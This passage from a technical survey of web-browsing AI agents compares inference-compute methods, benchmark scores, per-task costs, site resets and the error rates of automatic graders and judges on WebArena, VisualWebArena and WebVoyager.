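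The websites also changed. Andrade and colleagues repaired the benchmark before testing their agent, and the repairs alone raised the agent's score from 41% to 47%. In the original version, for example, an ordinary click couldn't reliably choose an option from a dropdown menu, so an agent trying to sort blankets by price could get stuck clicking. At 41%, the later agent would lead the two search agents by 12 and 7 points instead of 16 and 11.

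Andrade and colleagues also ran a plain agent on GPT-4o, which succeeded on 31% of tasks. In *ExACT*, plain GPT-4o scored 21.9%, and best-first search raised that to about 29%. A different agent program, possibly helped by the repairs, therefore raised GPT-4o's score as much as search did. If the 31% and the 47% come from the same version of the sites, changing the model added another 16 points, more than either search method added to GPT-4o.

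The comparison did not test search with Gemini, so these results don't rule out that search would help it. Verifier feedback helped Gemini more than it helped the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, probably because a stronger agent is better at acting on a correction.

### What the extra tokens bought

The next table compares several methods from earlier sections on the same scale. The last column divides each method's gain by the extra tokens it uses, measured in multiples of the tokens in one plain attempt.

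| Method | Model and benchmark | Gain | Tokens | Points per extra attempt's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 5 samples per step | gpt-oss-120b, WebArena-Lite | 3.6 | 4.8× | 0.9 |
| CATTS, best threshold | gpt-oss-120b, WebArena-Lite | 9.1 | 4.2× | 2.8 |
| Best-first search | GPT-4o, VisualWebArena | 7.3 | 4.9× | 1.9 |
| Reflective Monte Carlo search | GPT-4o, VisualWebArena | 11.8 | 9.3× | 1.4 |
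| Feedback at the stop command (SGV) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, VisualWebArena | 9 | 2.2× | 7.5 |
| Best of 10, Behavior Judge | GPT-5, OSWorld | 7.3 | At least 10× | At most 0.8 |

This ranking is crude, since the models, tasks and starting scores differ, but feedback at the stop command is far ahead. This is because it uses extra tokens only when the agent tries to stop, and the agent keeps the work it has already done. Voting draws extra samples even for easy clicks, and best-of-10 discards nine of its ten attempts.

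### Browser scores in late 2026

Ant Group's *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives some of the highest published browser scores. The agents come in two sizes, 9 and 27 billion parameters. REAL, the only benchmark here that earlier sections haven't covered, has 112 tasks on 11 replicas of real web applications.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | REAL | Odysseys, perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
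| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.3% | 55.3% | 27.3% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | – | – | 44.5% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3% | 72.3% | – | – |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 90.8% | 74.0% | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 93.4% | 78.3% | 80.2% | 66.3% |

Training Qwen3.6-27B into the larger UI-Venus model added 23 points on Online-Mind2Web, a gain that is hard to match with repeated attempts. MolmoWeb-8B reached 60.5% on the same benchmark with four attempts and a perfect selector, while UI-Venus-2-9B, which is about the same size, reached 74.0%.

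But the Odysseys results are a reason not to dismiss inference compute. UI-Venus-2-27B leads Claude Opus 4.6 there by 21.8 points when Opus has a limit of 100 steps. Doubling that limit to 200 raised Opus's score from 44.5% to 76.5%, a gain larger than the gap between the two models.

WebArena scores depend even more on the program around the model. In Gan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 with a memory module completed at most 35% of WebArena-Lite without extra guidance. *OpAgent* (2026) reached 71.6% on WebArena with a modular agent that has separate roles for recovering from errors. Its single trained model reached 38.1%, even when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded.

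*ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) scored 91.2% on 655 WebArena tasks by doing much of the work in advance. The system first explores a website and maps its pages and the operations each one allows. For each task, a model uses the map to write a complete program, which software then runs without calling the model for every click. If a step fails, the system falls back to ordinary step-by-step browsing. With the same model, the coding agent Claude Code scored 8.5 points lower, took 3.2 times as long and cost eight times as much. The savings covered the cost of exploring a site after 39 to 101 tasks, so the approach suits a company that uses one site all day but not someone making a single purchase.

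The largest laboratories publish few directly comparable results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch page, reports no success rate on WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web. It reports 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts. On the same test, gpt-oss-120b produced a right answer within ten attempts for 70.3% of questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 82.1% on WANDR, a test of agentic search, up from 68.7% for Fable 5.1.

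OpenAI reports that its newer model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop workflows, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These scores give partial credit and leave out tasks that need the internet. Partial-credit scores can be much higher than completion rates. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 earned 46.7% in partial credit but completed only 13.0% of the tasks.

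### One model at two effort settings

A model's scores at several effort levels would best show whether longer reasoning still helps, but such scores are hard to find for browser tasks. OpenAI reports only the highest score across effort levels. This doesn't show how the score changes with effort and, like picking the best of several thresholds, tends to make the score a little too high. Anthropic states the effort level for some of its scores, but gives only one level for each.

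The closest evidence is two results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld 2.0, which *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* reprints from the benchmark's leaderboard. The model's partial-credit score was 14.2% at medium effort and 20.0% at maximum effort, but it completed five of the 108 tasks (4.6%) at both settings. The extra effort got the agent further through the workflows without increasing the number it finished. With so few completed tasks, the test could easily have missed a small improvement. Desktop workflows that take hundreds of actions also aren't typical browsing.

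### The price of a step

A model call costs

(input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a web page of 4,000 tokens, the average in the WebArena data that Chae and colleagues collected, would cost 4 cents, and a 300-token reply would cost 1.5 cents. Input would make up 73% of the total, and adding instructions, screenshots and history would raise that share.

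Long reasoning makes the reply cost more than the page. An output token costs five times as much as an input token here, so this happens once the reply passes 800 tokens. A 3,000-token reply would cost 15 cents, nearly four times as much as the page.

The arithmetic is different for each way of adding compute:

- **More samples.** Five replies to the same prompt cost 11.5 cents if the provider charges for the page once, about twice the price of one reply. If the software sends the page five times at full price, they cost 27.5 cents.
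- **More steps, keeping only the latest page.** Ten steps use 40,000 page tokens and 20 steps use 80,000.
- **More steps, keeping every page.** Step t sends t pages, so n steps send 4,000 · n(n + 1)/2 tokens. That is 220,000 for ten steps and 840,000 for 20, almost four times as many.

Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the cost in the last case. But the calculation still shows why an agent's memory design can affect the bill more than its step limit does.

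Measured prices vary widely. Wei and colleagues, whose system switches between a small and a large model, tested the models separately and together on a corrected release of WebArena. The last column is their average time per request multiplied by the average number of steps, so it is approximate.

| Agent | Success | Cost per task | Steps | Time in model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.6% | $0.001 | 8.1 | 56 seconds |
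| GPT-5 mini | 55.0% | $0.053 | 13.8 | 153 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.1% | $0.335 | 9.9 | 194 seconds |
| AgentTrek-32B, switching to GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | $0.208 | 12.0 | 161 seconds |

GPT-5.2 scored 5 points higher than GPT-5 mini but cost six times as much. With a good verifier and a second attempt, GPT-5 mini could match it for much less money. Using SGV's error rates and the formula for two attempts, GPT-5 mini would rise from 55% to about 69% if all tasks were equally hard, and to about 61% if 30% of them were impossible for it. It would need a second attempt on about 41% of tasks, which would bring the cost to 7 or 8 cents per task, plus the verifier's calls. These estimates assume that the site resets between attempts, and nobody has run the comparison.

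Repeated attempts quickly become expensive with top-end models. *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, from Browser Use, the company behind the Browser-Use agent program, reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 tasks on live websites, 12 points more than GPT-5.5. The Claude run cost $580.87, or $5.81 per task, so best-of-ten would cost about $58 per task. The 12-point lead is only about two standard errors.

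Failed attempts account for much of the cost. Wei and colleagues found that failed attempts by EvoCUA-8B, a small desktop agent, were on average 2.8 times as long as successful ones. The agent succeeded on 43.3% of OSWorld tasks. If the ratio holds on OSWorld, 79% of the agent's steps went into failed attempts. Stopping hopeless attempts early could therefore save more than shortening successful ones.

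The timing of checks also matters. On WebArena, calling the large model when the small model seemed stuck or had reached a milestone gave 58.8% success at $0.21 per task, compared with 52.5% at $0.24 for calling it at the best fixed interval.

### Waiting, resets and blocked traffic

Token counts can understate how long a method takes. In the WebDreamer experiments, real tree search took about 11 times as long as a plain agent. *ExACT*, with a different setup, measured only four to five times as many tokens for a similar search.

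Resetting the sites adds a fixed amount of time to every independent attempt. Andrade and colleagues measured 4 minutes 31 seconds per task on the original VisualWebArena, and 5 minutes 58 seconds when the software reset the sites properly. Proper resets therefore add almost a minute and a half before each attempt begins. Their repaired version runs five copies at once and averages 50 seconds per task, including resets, but only because they control the servers.

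OpenAI sells a mode for GPT-6 Astra that runs up to twice as fast at twice the price. The company also reports that agents finish Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, though part of the speedup comes from an update to the software around the model.

On a live site, extra attempts may not be possible even when the budget allows them. Sites use CAPTCHAs and other checks against automated traffic, and ten attempts from one account look more suspicious than one. A block makes attempts fail together, so the pass@k formula for independent attempts no longer applies.

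Ant Group's researchers trained their models on synthetic CAPTCHAs partly because real ones stalled their data collection. On their own CAPTCHA test, UI-Venus-2-27B solved 79.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 16.0%. A score on live websites can therefore reflect whether an agent gets access to the sites as well as its skill at the task, and a method that sends more traffic may score lower than it would on a private copy of the same sites.

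### Graders that reject correct work

Rule-based graders are strict about form. On VisualWebArena attempts that people had labelled, Andrade and colleagues found that the original grader accepted only 58.2% of the successes and rejected 95.9% of the failures. After their corrections, it accepted 92% of the successes and rejected 100% of the failures.

Some instructions left out what the grader required. For example, tasks that began "Find me" required the agent to open the item's page, and an agent that only found the item in the search results scored 0. Other errors came from punctuation, number formats and time zones.

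A few tasks were graded too leniently instead. In one kind, the agent had to subscribe to every forum that met certain conditions, but no forum did. The grader checked only that there were no new subscriptions, so an agent that did nothing passed. Another grader used an image model to look for a certain object on the page and accepted the attempt if any picture matched, including small unrelated thumbnails.

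In October 2026, Gan and colleagues published a human audit of WebArena-Lite. They ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps, and with or without written guidance on how to use each site. Reviewers checked every attempt that the automatic grader had marked as failed. They changed a verdict only if the page, the screenshots or the final answer proved that the agent had met the request, and they didn't accept the agent's own claim of success as proof.

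| Setting | Grader's count | After review | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 15 steps with guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| 25 steps with guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The grader missed 15.5% to 24.6% of the successes, depending on the setting. In one case, the agent worked out the driving time between two towns but wrote its final action in the wrong format. In another, it entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report, and the reviewers left the result as a failure.

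These errors would have changed the conclusion about extra steps. By the grader's count, the agent without guidance completed six fewer tasks when the limit rose from 15 steps to 25, which a reader could have blamed on overthinking or aimless browsing. After review, the difference was one task. The measured benefit of guidance also changed, from zero to three tasks at 15 steps and from eight to six at 25 steps.

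The audit has its own bias. The reviewers looked only at failures, so they could add successes but not remove any, and the corrected scores may be too high. Each setting also had only one run per task. With 25 steps, the guidance turned 20 failures into successes and 14 successes into failures, a net gain of six that could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

The reviewers also recorded the causes of the 102 real failures in the best setting. Repeated scrolling up and down caused 32, and unfinished exploration and premature answers caused 13 each. Of the 40 failures that ran out of steps and allowed a progress check, only eight had reached 80% of their subgoals, and the average peak across the 40 was 56%. More steps might have helped some of those eight succeed, but most of the others needed a different approach.

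### Judges that accept failures, and sites that change

An automatic GPT-4o judge gave UI-Venus its 93.4% on WebVoyager. When Rosset and colleagues tested the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o on their in-house attempts, it accepted 45% of the failures. If it did the same here and accepted every real success, an agent with a true success rate of 88% would score 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.45 = 93.4%. The judge's error rates for UI-Venus are unknown, so this only illustrates how much error is possible near the top of the scale.

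The WebVoyager tasks have changed too. The version that the report uses has 595 tasks instead of 643, because its maintainers removed about 48 that were no longer possible. They also gave about 50 others new dates. Scores on this version aren't strictly comparable with scores on an older one, and even on the same task list, prices, pop-ups and blocks can differ between runs. The best way to limit these differences is to run both methods on the same tasks at about the same time.

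Two corrected releases solve part of the problem, but neither makes old scores comparable with new ones. WebArena-Verified, which Wei and colleagues used, has audited tasks and reference answers, and its scoring is deterministic. Andrade and colleagues released their repaired VisualWebArena with a 305-task subset whose scores stay within about a point of the full benchmark's.

### How these errors distort a gain

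If a grader makes the same kinds of error for two methods, it shrinks the difference between them:

measured gain = (TPR + TNR − 1) × real gain.

With the rates for VisualWebArena's original grader, the factor is 0.582 + 0.959 − 1 = 0.54, so a real gain of 10 points would be measured as 5.4 points, which small experiments would often fail to detect.

The formula fails when a method changes the kind of mistake the agent makes. If a verifier prompts the agent to open the item's page before stopping, the agent may satisfy a hidden requirement and score higher, even though the user already had the answer. A longer step limit can lower the score if the agent finds the answer but keeps clicking and changes the final state that the grader inspects.

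Results from repeated attempts are especially sensitive to both kinds of error. Wrongly accepted failures inflate pass@k, as they may have done for MolmoWeb. If the grader can never accept a correct answer on some task, every attempt is marked as a failure, and the task looks too hard for the agent. This may be true of some of the 15% of WebArena tasks that Surfer 2 failed ten times in a row.

Grading errors can also inflate best-of-N scores if the selector and the grader are the same model, or models that make similar errors. The selector then favours the failures that the grader will accept. Changes left over from earlier runs also distort the measurements, and Gan and colleagues suspect at least one case of this in their own data.

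Some reported gains are less fragile. SGV feedback raised the agent's score on VisualWebArena by 7 points both before the repairs to the benchmark (from 41% to 48%) and after them (from 47% to 54%).
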